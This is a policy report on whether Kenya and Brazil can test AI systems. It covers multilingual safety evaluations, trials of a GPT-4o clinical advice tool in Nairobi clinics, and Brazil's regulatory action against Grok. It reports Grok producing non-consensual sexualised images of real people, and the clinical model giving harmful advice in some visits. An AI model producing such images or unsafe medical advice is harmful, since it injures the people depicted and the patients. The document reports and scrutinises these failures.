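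An experiment in *The Language Barrier* (2024) helps to explain the problem. The researchers translated a standard set of safety training examples into several languages and trained a model on each version. Training in widely used languages made the model less harmful and better at following instructions, but training in a low-resource language brought little or no improvement. This is probably because the model wasn't proficient enough in the language to learn from the examples.

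*MPO* (2025) examined the same weakness inside three small open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. It measured how strongly each model preferred a safe answer to a harmful one, using 100 safety questions translated into each language. The preference was clearly weaker in low-resource languages. The researchers used Google's translation service, so bad translations may explain some of the difference, as they may in the network's tests.

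By contrast, the joint exercises found no consistent pattern for agents across languages, and in the second exercise results in Swahili were fairly close to those in English except on jailbreaking. This may be partly because a model with poor Swahili can look safe when its answers are too incoherent to help anyone do harm. Models have also become better at Swahili since 2024, and the effect on safety is unclear. A more fluent model is more likely to recognise a harmful request, but it would also give more useful help if it complied.

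By October 2026 the network had published no newer joint exercise, so its evidence on Swahili dates from 2025 and covers models that companies have since replaced. This is a serious gap for Kenya, where 42.1% of internet-using adults used AI tools, the highest rate of any country in a global survey. Byaruhanga points out in *Kenya Doesn't Have an AI Regulation Gap, It Has an Accountability Gap* that these tools are mostly American chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The second exercise tested none of these chatbots, and the third withheld the names of the models it tested.

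### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues used the public reports on all three exercises to record what each member did. The table shows the number of exercises in which each member did each kind of work. Singapore and Britain have a recorded role in all three, and every other member has one in two. "Designed" means the institute led an exercise or part of one, or contributed something new, such as tasks, metrics or its own variation of the test.

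| Members | Ran models | Designed | Led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | None | None | None |
| Kenya | None | One | None |
| European Union | One | None | None |
| South Korea | One | One | None |
| France | One | Two | None |
| Australia | Two | Two | None |
| Japan, United States | One each | One each | One each |
| Britain, Singapore | All three | All three | All three |

Kenya and Canada are the only members with no recorded model runs. Canada translated and annotated Cantonese and Farsi in the second exercise and Farsi in the third, wrote the analysis for both languages, and helped with the cybersecurity results. Kenya did similar work and also wrote new tasks, so by this count it did more than Canada.

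Poverty alone can't explain why a member runs no models. Canada ran none, although it is rich, has strong AI research and almost certainly could have. Japan, also rich, ran none in the third exercise. A simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that the leading institutes set up the software once and ran everything on it, while the other members did the language work that only they could do.

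This doesn't prove that Kenya had a choice. Canada may have skipped the work because someone else was doing it, and Kenya because it lacked the means. In the third exercise, four members that weren't leading designed something new, and Kenya was the only one of them that ran nothing. Adan and colleagues say the documents can't show whether either country chose its role. A good test would be whether each country could take over the work if Singapore left the network. Canada could within months, but nobody has shown that Kenya could.

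A shortage of compute is unlikely to stop Kenya from running these tests. Testing two models on all 699 prompts produces 1,398 answers. At the previous section's estimate of 2,400 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, that costs about $34. An agent uses more tokens because it works in several steps, but even at 50,000 tokens per task, the 312 Swahili runs would cost about $160. Kenya could run all the tests through APIs, without GPUs.

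Staff time costs more, but the cost is not prohibitive. If an annotator needs three minutes to check an ordinary answer and ten to check an agent's, checking everything would take about 120 hours, or three weeks of one person's work. Someone would also have to set up the software and fix broken tools. Kenya's four named contributors could probably do this if it were their full-time job, but there is no public record of whether it is.

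Singapore published the prompts and metrics from the second exercise with its Moonshot software, so Kenya, or a university in Dar es Salaam, could rerun that test in Swahili on any model it can access. The records do not give Kenya the same right to rerun the agent tests, even though it wrote some of the tasks.

### Is taking part enough?

Supporters of the arrangement can point out that the second exercise needed over 6,000 newly translated prompts and fluent annotators for ten languages, which no single institute has. Running everything in one place also keeps the settings the same, so a difference between the Swahili and French results is less likely to come from the equipment. Japan and Australia repeated some of the tests on their own set-ups to check this. If all ten members ran everything, the network would mostly pay ten times for the same answers.

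Kenya has gained skills from the work. In February 2025 its team annotated Swahili answers to questions that others had written, and by July it was writing tasks, building tools and analysing hacking tests. The members also share what they learn. In 2026 the network finished its first guidance for outside testers, on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and keeping logs, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute. A new institute in Nairobi could follow this guidance and avoid many beginner's mistakes.

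Adan and colleagues object that a country can take part in every exercise and still be unable to test a model alone. In their terms, Kenya has gained some design authority but no infrastructure authority. Singapore and Britain decided what counted as a failure and how to score it. Kenya's fraud tasks were the only ones based on local risks. People in Singapore ran those tasks and chose the judges. The paper proposes that each member should lead the work on at least one type of harm, get direct access to the models, and be free to publish separately and keep using the tests it helped to build.

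I think the defence is right about specialisation, and it makes sense for Singapore to run the shared tests. But I think the critics are also right about what Kenya still lacks. The shared tests were designed around the network's questions about methods, and their anonymous scores for old models can't help with Kenya's own questions, such as which chatbot a county government should buy. The French institute advises testers with limited resources to start from the decision that the results will inform, then run light tests to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

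The easiest improvement would be for the institutes to give Kenya the agent tasks and tools, because they have already translated them. Kenya could then run the Swahili tests each year on the chatbots that Kenyans use, publish the models' names and have its own staff check the answers. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members have already agreed that evaluations should take account of different languages and cultures, so they would find it hard to refuse to share the materials. The tests would cost a few hundred dollars a model, so the proposed Kenya AI Safety Institute could run them before it has any GPUs, provided that it has staff.

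## Testing medical AI in African clinics

Penda Health, which runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, has used an API to test an AI model in tens of thousands of patient visits. Researchers recorded the model's cost and its effect on care, so the clinics are a good place to check whether a useful local safety test needs much compute.

Clinical officers see most of Penda's patients. They study for three years, spend a supervised year as interns, and often have no senior doctor to ask. In February 2024 Penda added a button to its medical records software that sent the officer's notes, without names, to an AI model for comment. By July 2024 that model was OpenAI's GPT-4o. In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the notes automatically as the officer types. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious warning. The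 officer must acknowledge a red warning but doesn't have to follow it.

### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared officers with and without the tool in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the officers in each clinic, so 57 had it and 49 did not. The paper reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579, so two digits are probably wrong.

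OpenAI chose 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table covers the period from March, after officers had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the reductions the researchers reported.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
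| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

The tool had no clear benefit for patients. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Staff safety reports included one death in each group. The patient who died in the AI group was an infant with low oxygen. The tool had issued red warnings recommending oxygen, but the officer may never have seen them because the display was unreliable at the time.

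OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, ten at Penda and one for Nairobi County, so nearly all had an interest in a good result. Random allocation and raters who didn't know the groups reduce that worry. A bigger weakness is that the doctors judged visits from notes without seeing the patients. By the end, officers with the tool wrote notes about a fifth longer than their colleagues did, and a visit looks better when the officer has described it fully. The doctors also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Pairs of doctors scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

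Asking patients instead would not solve this problem. Patients given medicine that the doctors judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate medicine (7.9% against 12.3%). Many patients are presumably satisfied with an antibiotic they didn't need.

### The randomised trial

A trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes began four days after that study ended. It enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 officers in all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda credits and technical advice for building the tool, but it had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication.

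The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment reversed the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the others. The trial therefore does not show that the tool prevents treatment failure, though it may reduce it slightly.

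The notes improved again. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool. But there was no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or in how they treated high blood pressure. The tool helps officers write better notes, but the evidence that it changes what they do for patients is much weaker.

The trial may also have missed a real benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was optimistic for software that officers can ignore. Officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of 1,000 visits with red warnings. During the earlier study, Penda had coached officers and shown them how they ranked against colleagues, and treatment errors fell clearly only after that coaching began. The trial added no such incentives. Some officers in the control group had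 probably used the tool until a few days before the trial, and may have kept habits they learned from it.

Some benefits are also too rare for a trial of this size to measure. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credited the tool with helping to catch a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. Neither this one case nor a 14-day measure of treatment failure can show how often the tool helps in this way.

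Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% would take roughly 40,000 patients under the trial's assumptions about clustering and drop-out. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000. The model cost $0.04 per patient, or about $190 for the whole AI group, and would cost about $800 in a trial of 40,000. The main expense is paying research assistants to enrol every patient, get written consent and phone them on days 3 and 14.

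### How often the advice was harmful

A trial that compares averages can miss dangerous advice, so reviewers also need to read the model's output. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a review of the earlier version with the button. Thirty Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, using national guidelines and their own judgement.

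They found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and officers followed it at least partly in 67 of those (58%). When an officer's original notes contained a risk to the patient, the tool helped remove or reduce it only 22% of the time. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed by the advice.

Some of the model's mistakes involved local usage or conditions, so a tester in San Francisco could easily miss them. The model took "FGC", which officers use for "fair general condition", to mean female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

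Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate were 7.8%, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups probably defined harm differently. The doctors may have been too strict. In many of their most serious cases, the model failed to challenge an officer's mistake, and one doctor reported 10 of the 37. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to leave this kind of review to the organisation that runs the tool.

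Generating the advice for all 1,469 visits cost $7.81. The doctors did about 1,600 reviews, including second readings of a tenth of the cases. If each review took 15 minutes, the total was 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work for one doctor.

### Scans from Africa, analysis in Barcelona

An older study of a different kind of AI also needed very little hardware. In *Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues (2023) trained a model on scans from 1,792 pregnant women in Spain to recognise which part of the fetus an image shows. The model worked well on Danish scans, but its results on scans from Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria were worse and less consistent. Retraining its last four layers on a few local images raised recall, the share of images of each type that the model correctly identifies,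 to about 92% in the African hospitals.

Each African country supplied scans from only 25 patients. The researchers used half for retraining and half for testing, so each country's result depends on about a dozen women. They also filled gaps in the African sets with Spanish images. If they did this in the test sets too, as their description suggests, at least 40% of the images in each African country's test set came from Spain, which could have made the results look better.

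African hospitals collected the scans, and researchers in Barcelona analyzed them on one Nvidia gaming card. Adan and colleagues count ten co-authors from African institutions, all credited for collecting images. They conclude that a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation held the African sites back, rather than a lack of hardware. Expertise may not have been lacking at every site, since one of the ten worked in a medical image processing group at Nile University in Egypt. An equally likely reason for the division of work is that the Barcelona team started the project, already had the Spanish model and only needed scans.

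### The Kenyan critique of HealthBench

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, uses an AI model to grade answers against criteria written by doctors. In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that these criteria depend too much on individual doctors' opinions. Gitau leads Qhala, the Kenyan start-up building a model for African languages. A criterion written by a doctor in a rich country may include habits that don't suit a Kenyan clinic, and a model could lose points for following Kenya's guidelines. The team also objects that the benchmark has few questions on neglected tropical diseases and that the automated grader may be biased.

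Mutisya and colleagues propose linking each scoring criterion to a dated version of a clinical guideline. Criteria backed by stronger evidence, as rated by the standard GRADE system, would count for more. Local conditions could override the general rule. For example, a model wouldn't lose points for leaving out a scan that the clinic can't do. The scores would also reflect later patient outcomes, and developers could use them to train models.

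The evidence from Penda only partly supports the critique. In the safety review, doctors judged that 99% of GPT-4o's advice agreed with local guidelines, although nobody had given the model those guidelines. But officers using the newer version, which did have a summary of guidelines, still asked for better Kenyan guidance on meningitis, heart attacks and dangerously high blood pressure. Clinics in Nairobi also probably treat few of the tropical diseases that worry the critics, so testing in rural clinics might reveal many more mismatches.

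Nobody has carried out the proposal. Adan and colleagues attribute this to infrastructure that the Kenyan team doesn't control. That reasonably explains why nobody has done the training, which needs GPUs and a model the team can modify, but not why nobody has run a test. At the 2,400 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens estimated in the previous sections, running all 5,000 conversations through a model would cost about $120, plus the cost of grading. Turning guidelines into thousands of scoring criteria and paying doctors to check them would be the larger job.

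OpenAI does not appear to have replied, but researchers elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. *GAPS* (2025) makes a similar criticism of HealthBench and describes software that uses GRADE to write scoring criteria automatically from guidelines, so the Kenyan proposal looks practical. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) translated HealthBench into Japanese, ran two models on it and concluded that Japan needs its own version. The poor fit with local medicine therefore extends beyond Africa, though Japan has more money to fix it.

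### Herbal remedies without African authors

Researchers can also test models on African medicine without an African partner. *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had four authors, from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Google Research, none of them at an African institution. They searched published studies for herbal remedies from ten African countries and kept more than 100 with reported results comparable to those of a Western treatment. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the first author checked them.

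The team tested five open-weight medical models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Without extra context, the models tended to choose Western drugs over herbal remedies. Adding local details to the prompt reduced this tendency, more in some models than in others. The team also traced which words in the prompt pushed a model towards an answer. This method requires the model's weights, so an outsider couldn't use it on GPT-4o. The team applied it to the three smaller models, each of which would fit on a single gaming graphics card.

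The main problem is interpreting the score, which counts a preference for the Western drug as bias. The data include bitter leaf as a malaria remedy in Uganda, but a Ugandan doctor might consider it safe for a model to recommend standard malaria drugs first. The published studies behind the data can't establish how a clinic should treat a malaria patient, and a few local clinicians on the team would have made the results much more useful.

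### What the tests needed

Only the studies that trained a model or examined a model's internal workings needed a GPU, and one GPU was enough for most of that work. The studies' other requirements were harder to meet.

| Requirement | How the Penda studies met it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Penda's own records, with names removed | The clinic network, within data protection law |
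| Clinicians' time | 30 Kenyan doctors for the safety review, six for the trial; OpenAI chose the 108 in the 2025 study | The clinic network, if it has the money |
| Ethics approval | A Kenyan ethics committee, the national research commission and county governments | Kenyan authorities |
| Access to the model | OpenAI's API | OpenAI |
| Right to publish | OpenAI helped to write the 2025 study but had no say over the trial | The researchers, unless a funding or access agreement limits them |

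A clinic network can meet most of these requirements itself. Penda already had digital records and a general consent form, which patients had agreed to in 78% of eligible visits in the 2025 study. Few public clinics in the region have comparable records, so this would probably be the hardest requirement for them to meet. Penda also found doctors easily. When it advertised on social media for reviewers, 162 people applied for what became 30 places.

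A network's freedom to publish depends mainly on who pays for the testing. A network that pays its own API bill, or takes a foundation's grant, can publish bad results without asking the developer. If the developer pays, then before the work starts the network should get a written agreement that it can publish the results. Researchers who probe models can still lose their access or face legal threats, as Adan and colleagues point out.

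OpenAI controls the model, so Penda can't keep a copy of the version its doctors checked. The trial tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and its results came out on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI began giving selected companies GPT-5.6. Penda designed AI Consult to work with other models, which would let it switch if OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o or raised the price, but someone would have to repeat the safety review.

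An open-weight model would remove much of this dependence. HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions about pregnancy and vaccination. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026), Nigerian doctors rated its models' answers without knowing which model had written them. The test wasn't fully independent, because six of the paper's authors worked for HelpMum. But HelpMum can keep the exact models that the doctors rated. A model this small may be worse than the best closed models.

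Penda's tests went ahead because the company, its funders and the researchers wanted them. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

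## Regulators in Brazil and Kenya

Neither Kenya nor Brazil has an AI law that requires a regulator to check a tool like Penda's. Both countries have bills, and until their parliaments pass them, officials who want to question a foreign AI company have to rely on older laws about data, consumers and children. In January 2026, ANPD, Brazil's data protection agency, relied on such laws to question the company behind Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. Its inspectors tested Grok using the free version and photographs of a colleague.

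### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies has had it since March 2025. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy drafting the special committee's opinion, had not filed it by 5 November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).

Ribeiro first planned to finish by the end of 2025. In late May 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, expected the opinion on 9 June and a vote before the end of the year (TNOnline, *Câmara vai votar a IA, diz Motta*). On 9 June, Motta said the text wasn't ready and that he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*).

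Motta needs the agreement because the bill began in the Senate, so any change by the Chamber sends it back there. The Chamber has attached about 40 related bills to it. *Regular a inteligência artificial sem sufocar o futuro* (Diniz and Redondo, 2026) describes the main competing bill, PL 762/2026, which focuses on sectors where an error can cost lives, rights or essential services.

The Senate's text sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some uses, such as autonomous weapons, and sets stricter rules for high-risk ones, including self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and recruitment. People would have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Developers would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used and pay its owners. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, so if Congress passed it in March 2027, the high-risk rules would apply from March 2029.

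Companies would also have to produce a lot of technical evidence. For a high-risk system, they would keep logs, test its reliability, check it for discrimination and write an assessment of its likely impact. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models would document their tests before release and the risks they couldn't remove.

Regulators need staff who can understand these documents. Suppose a recruitment company reports that its software shortlisted 30% of white applicants and 24% of Black applicants. Chance could easily explain the gap if each group had 200 people, but almost certainly not if each had 2,000. An official can work this out without a GPU, but has to know some statistics and ask how many people applied. A general-purpose model is harder to judge, because the official has to decide whether the company's testers tried hard enough to make it misbehave, in Portuguese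 as well as English.

Ribeiro wants to take the risk categories out of the law and let regulators decide what counts as high-risk, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*. He argues that a technology may be dangerous when it first appears and much safer after testing. His argument is sensible, but the change would leave the hardest technical judgement in the bill to agencies that are short of technical staff.

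### What ANPD has to work with

The Senate's text would put ANPD in charge of regulating AI. The agency already interprets and enforces the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law. It can write rules, inspect companies and fine them up to 2% of their Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million (about $10 million) per violation. In September 2025 the government put it in charge of enforcing the ECA Digital, a new law protecting children online that took effect in 2026.

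ANPD began work in November 2020 with 36 management posts and a staff entirely on loan from other public bodies. Most of its staff were still on loan in 2025, according to ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). In a presentation to the Chamber, ANPD counted 218 people in September 2025, including contractors and interns. It expected to bring in 213 temporary staff during 2026, on contracts of up to five years, and the law that made it a full regulatory agency also created 200 permanent specialist posts. If it fills all of these without losing anyone, its workforce will nearly triple.

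The annual report compares ANPD's results for 2025 with its own targets:

| Measure | Target for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planned purchases carried out | At least 80% | 35% of the plan, or 48% by value |
| Staff turnover | Below 35% | 27.6% |
| Enforcement priorities completed | Above 90% | 67% |
| New rules published from its agenda | 2 | 0 |
| Technical studies published | 5 | 3 |
| Average length of penalty cases | 10% shorter | No case finished |

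Penalty cases had been getting slower before this, from an average of 474 days in 2023 to 609 in 2024. The agency's baseline was 288 days.

ANPD reports that its budget has grown but gives no amount. It carried out a third of its purchasing plan, so it is probably shorter of staff than of money, although some of the unfinished purchases were close to completion. ANPD met its target while losing more than a quarter of its staff in a year, and turnover that high makes it hard to build up a team of AI testers.

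### The Grok case

Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's company, which also owned X. In early January 2026, users discovered that they could use it to digitally undress people in photographs. The researcher Genevieve Oh estimated that on 5 and 6 January it produced 6,700 sexually suggestive or nude images an hour. Other leading AI image sites averaged 79 an hour, according to Portal 6's *Governo recomenda suspensão de contas que usaram Grok para despir mulheres* (2026).

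ANPD received complaints from the deputy Erika Hilton, the consumer group Idec, the children's charity Instituto Alana and the president's communications office. Its inspectors had already started testing on 9 January, after the first press reports. A technical note (ANPD, 2026) describes their work over the next week.

The inspectors first asked Grok for explicit nude images of a particular person without supplying a photo. Grok made the images but blurred them and blocked the download. It refused to remove the blur or to make similar images of fictional people. The inspectors then uploaded photos of a member of their staff, and Grok put the person in different clothes and in an intimate, sexualised scene. The inspectors used no images of children.

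The test was cheap and sensible, but the note has no count of attempts, list of prompts or success rate. The inspectors used two websites, grok.com and grokimagine.ai, and it isn't clear from the note which one altered the photos. A defence lawyer would certainly ask which it was, because the second may not belong to xAI.

ANPD also used X's own documents against it. X has banned sexual images made without consent since 2019, and its rules explicitly cover digitally altered ones. In an earlier inquiry into Grok's training data, X had told ANPD that its security team rated the general risks as minimal. That assessment covered only text answers, because ANPD had asked before Grok could make video or audio. The rest of the evidence came from the press and foreign regulators. Britain's Ofcom had opened an investigation, Italy's data protection authority had issued a warning, and Malaysia and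 Indonesia had restricted access to Grok.

ANPD's legal argument did not depend on an AI law. A fake image of an identifiable person is personal data, so making one counts as processing that person's data, and X had no legal basis for doing so. Although the user types the request, ANPD held X responsible too because the company had deliberately built the tool into its network.

On 20 January ANPD, the federal prosecutors (MPF) and the national consumer secretariat (Senacon) sent X a joint recommendation. They argued that X was a co-author of the images, so the legal protection for sites that merely host other people's posts probably didn't apply. They also relied on a rule that foreign companies serving the Brazilian public must obey Brazilian privacy law.

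They asked X to stop every version of Grok from making such images and to report by 27 January what it had done. Diario de Pernambuco's *Governo e MPF recomendam que X impeça conteúdos sexualizados indevidos* (2026) reports that they also asked X to set up a procedure within 30 days for finding and deleting existing images, suspend the accounts responsible, send monthly reports, open a complaints channel and write a data protection impact report. Idec, which had asked for Grok's suspension, compared the requests to sending a polite letter to a forest fire.

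The fix X announced on 14 January applied to Grok's account on the social network. On 20 January the newspaper O Globo still got such images from the separate Grok app, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo e MPF pedem "medidas imediatas" ao X, de Elon Musk*. The agencies wrote that X's measures had failed ANPD's tests, but those tests ended two days after the fix, so in January the evidence that it had failed came partly from journalists.

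X replied that it had removed thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. The three bodies found no evidence for these numbers, and their technical teams could still produce the images. On 11 February they moved from recommendations to orders, according to Brasil 247's *Grok continua sob acusação de graves violações na geração de imagens*. ANPD ordered X to block the misuse in all versions and plans. Senacon demanded a report with verifiable numbers, including how many images X had detected and how long it took to respond. The prosecutors required monthly reports and warned of daily fines and criminal liability for disobedience.

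ANPD issued a binding order 33 days after its first test, while the average penalty case finished in 2024 took 609 days. ANPD can issue this kind of preventive order much faster because it doesn't have to establish guilt.

The effect on Grok was partial. X stopped Grok's mass undressing of people in replies to posts, according to O Liberal's *MPF e governo mandam Grok, do X, não produzir conteúdo sexualizado*, though pressure from a dozen other governments probably contributed at least as much as Brazil's. In June, *Investigação mostra que IA de Elon Musk continua a gerar nudes falsos* (Salvatico, 2026) reported that people were still using Grok to create and host pornographic fakes of celebrities and female politicians.

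The effect on Brazilian oversight was larger. Under a 2026 decree on protecting women online, ANPD has begun monitoring providers of AI applications and app stores, including their default settings and how they manage systemic risks. In August X filed a compliance plan for the election campaign with the electoral authorities. The plan covered Grok, but X (2026) wrote that the controls in it reflected the company's own technical choices. On 27 November ANPD, the justice ministry and the federal police were checking AI platforms' safeguards against sexual images of children, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026).

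ANPD can also impose large fines. In August 2026 it fined TikTok R$153.7 million (about $30 million) for failing to protect children's data (ANPD, 2026), and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, agreed to a plan to correct the problems. Fines are capped at R$50 million per violation, so this one must cover at least four violations.

### What Brazil plans to add

After several postponements, the Chamber planned to vote on a digital competition bill on 3 December 2026. The bill would still need the Senate's approval. It would let Cade, the competition authority, impose rules in advance on very large technology companies, such as requiring a company to disclose how it ranks products in search results. The revenue thresholds are R$5 billion in Brazil and R$50 billion worldwide, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Câmara adia votação de projeto de regulação econômica de big techs*.

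The bill's rapporteur narrowed it the day before to win votes. A company would have to meet all six tests of market power instead of four, and Cade's rules could cover only the services named in its decision, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Câmara tenta votar regulação econômica das big techs nesta quinta-feira (3)*. The bill could matter for AI if a dominant company pushed its own chatbot on customers, but it would not give anyone the power to test whether the chatbot was safe.

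The federal government's plan for testing is a National Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and Trustworthy AI at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, with about R$50 million over two years. The supercomputer planned for Macaíba has an estimated price of R$959 million, about nineteen times as much. Half of the centre's money could still employ 50 people for two years at R$250,000 a year each, and the university already has a machine that can run a big open-weight model.

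A testing team of fifty people would be substantial by the standards of either region. ANPD has the power a university lacks to compel companies to hand over their records, but it doesn't have enough engineers. It has already drawn on the University of São Paulo, which ANPD lists as the source of the technical team for its AI sandbox, a pilot in which companies try out systems under supervision. The first cycle began in March 2026 and, according to ANPD, only prepared the companies' infrastructure. An agreement for ANPD to obtain evidence and the centre in Minas Gerais to analyse it would make both institutions more useful.

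Brazil could instead have set up a safety institute like Britain's. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, proposed one after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, in a report published with the foreign policy think tank CEBRI. Experts from government, companies and universities would jointly run the proposed AI Safety and Opportunities Institute. It would give advice, adapt existing testing methods and work with institutes abroad, but would have no power to regulate.

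Microsoft partly funded the report, a possible conflict of interest because the report mainly recommends a body that would have no regulatory power over Microsoft. The first safety institutes in other countries also had no regulatory powers. The proposal seems to have gone no further than the report. Brazil has not joined the international network that Kenya belongs to, and the centre in Minas Gerais is the closest thing to the proposed body that the government has agreed to fund.

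### Kenya's bill and its many bodies

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 would regulate AI according to its risk to health, safety, rights, the environment and society. It defines a high-risk system as one that poses "significant risks" in these areas, and later regulations would supply the detail. Health, education, farming, finance, employment, security and public administration would probably all count as high-risk, according to EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026).

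The bill would require companies that provide or use high-risk systems to assess the risks and the effect on human rights before launch, arrange human oversight and report every year. They would also have to keep records, including documentation of the training data, for at least five years. Anyone generating images of real people would have to label them and, in some cases, get those people's consent, so the bill would directly cover a case like Grok.

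The record-keeping rule will be hardest to enforce against foreign developers. OpenAI doesn't publish what it trained GPT-4o on, and Penda, a clinic network in Nairobi, could not supply those records if a Kenyan official asked for them. Regulators tend to pursue the companies they can reach most easily, so they could end up holding Penda responsible for OpenAI's records. The regulations should state which records developers and clinics must each keep.

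The bill would set up an independent AI Commissioner to classify AI systems, audit them and monitor them after release. It would also set up a committee to advise on risks and jobs. EY writes that the commissioner would enforce the Data Protection Act, but EY probably means the AI law, since Kenya already has a Data Protection Commissioner. EY does not mention funding for either body.

Kenya's government has also drafted an AI policy that would set up its own bodies. President William Ruto's cabinet formed a Standing Cabinet Committee on AI on 30 June 2026 to coordinate these efforts. CIPIT thinks the committee could settle disputes between ministries over responsibilities and resources.

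| Body | Status | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Standing Cabinet Committee on AI | Exists since June 2026 | Steer the national strategy and coordinate ministries |
| Data Protection Commissioner | Exists | Enforce the Data Protection Act |
| AI Commissioner | In the bill | Classify, audit and monitor AI systems |
| Advisory Committee on AI | In the bill | Advise on risks, ethics and jobs |
| Steering committee, statutory council and ministry secretariat | In the draft policy | Oversee and coordinate |
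| Kenya AI Safety Institute | In the draft policy | Test high-risk systems before wide use |

Only the AI Commissioner and the safety institute would examine AI systems, and their work would overlap. Kenya has few people who can do this work, and the four who contributed to the international tests could not staff both bodies. The draft data policy warns against separate laws with no common framework, which may be the result if parliament passes the bill before the government finishes the policy.

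The Data Protection Commissioner is the only one of these officials with legal power over AI companies today. The highest fine the office can impose is 5 million shillings, or 1% of annual turnover if that is lower. Neither EY nor CIPIT reports the size of the office's staff or budget.

| | Brazil | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| AI bill | Senate passed it; the Chamber has not voted | Published, not yet law |
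| Laws in use now | Data protection, consumer and child protection laws | Mainly the Data Protection Act |
| Highest data protection fine | R$50 million per violation (about $10 million) | 5 million shillings (under $40,000) |
| Who would decide what is high-risk | The law in the Senate's text; regulators in Ribeiro's version | The AI Commissioner |
| Official test of a named foreign AI product | Grok, in January and February 2026 | None made public |

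### Are rules empty without testing capacity?

Sceptics say that a regulator that can't test a model has to trust whatever the company reports. Others reply that a small agency mostly needs legal authority, because it can require companies to prove their products are safe, use the results of richer countries' tests, and act on complaints.

The Grok case is good evidence that regulators can get results by acting on complaints and putting the burden of proof on the company. ANPD had no AI law or special access, and it did not need GPUs. X had to show that its fix worked, and when it sent numbers without evidence, the agencies treated the missing evidence as a reason to issue orders. Kenya had a similar success with Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman that scanned people's irises in exchange for cryptocurrency. The government suspended Worldcoin in 2023, and in May 2025 the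 High Court ordered it to delete the data. The ruling rested largely on the lack of a proper impact assessment or valid consent, so nobody had to test the scanner.

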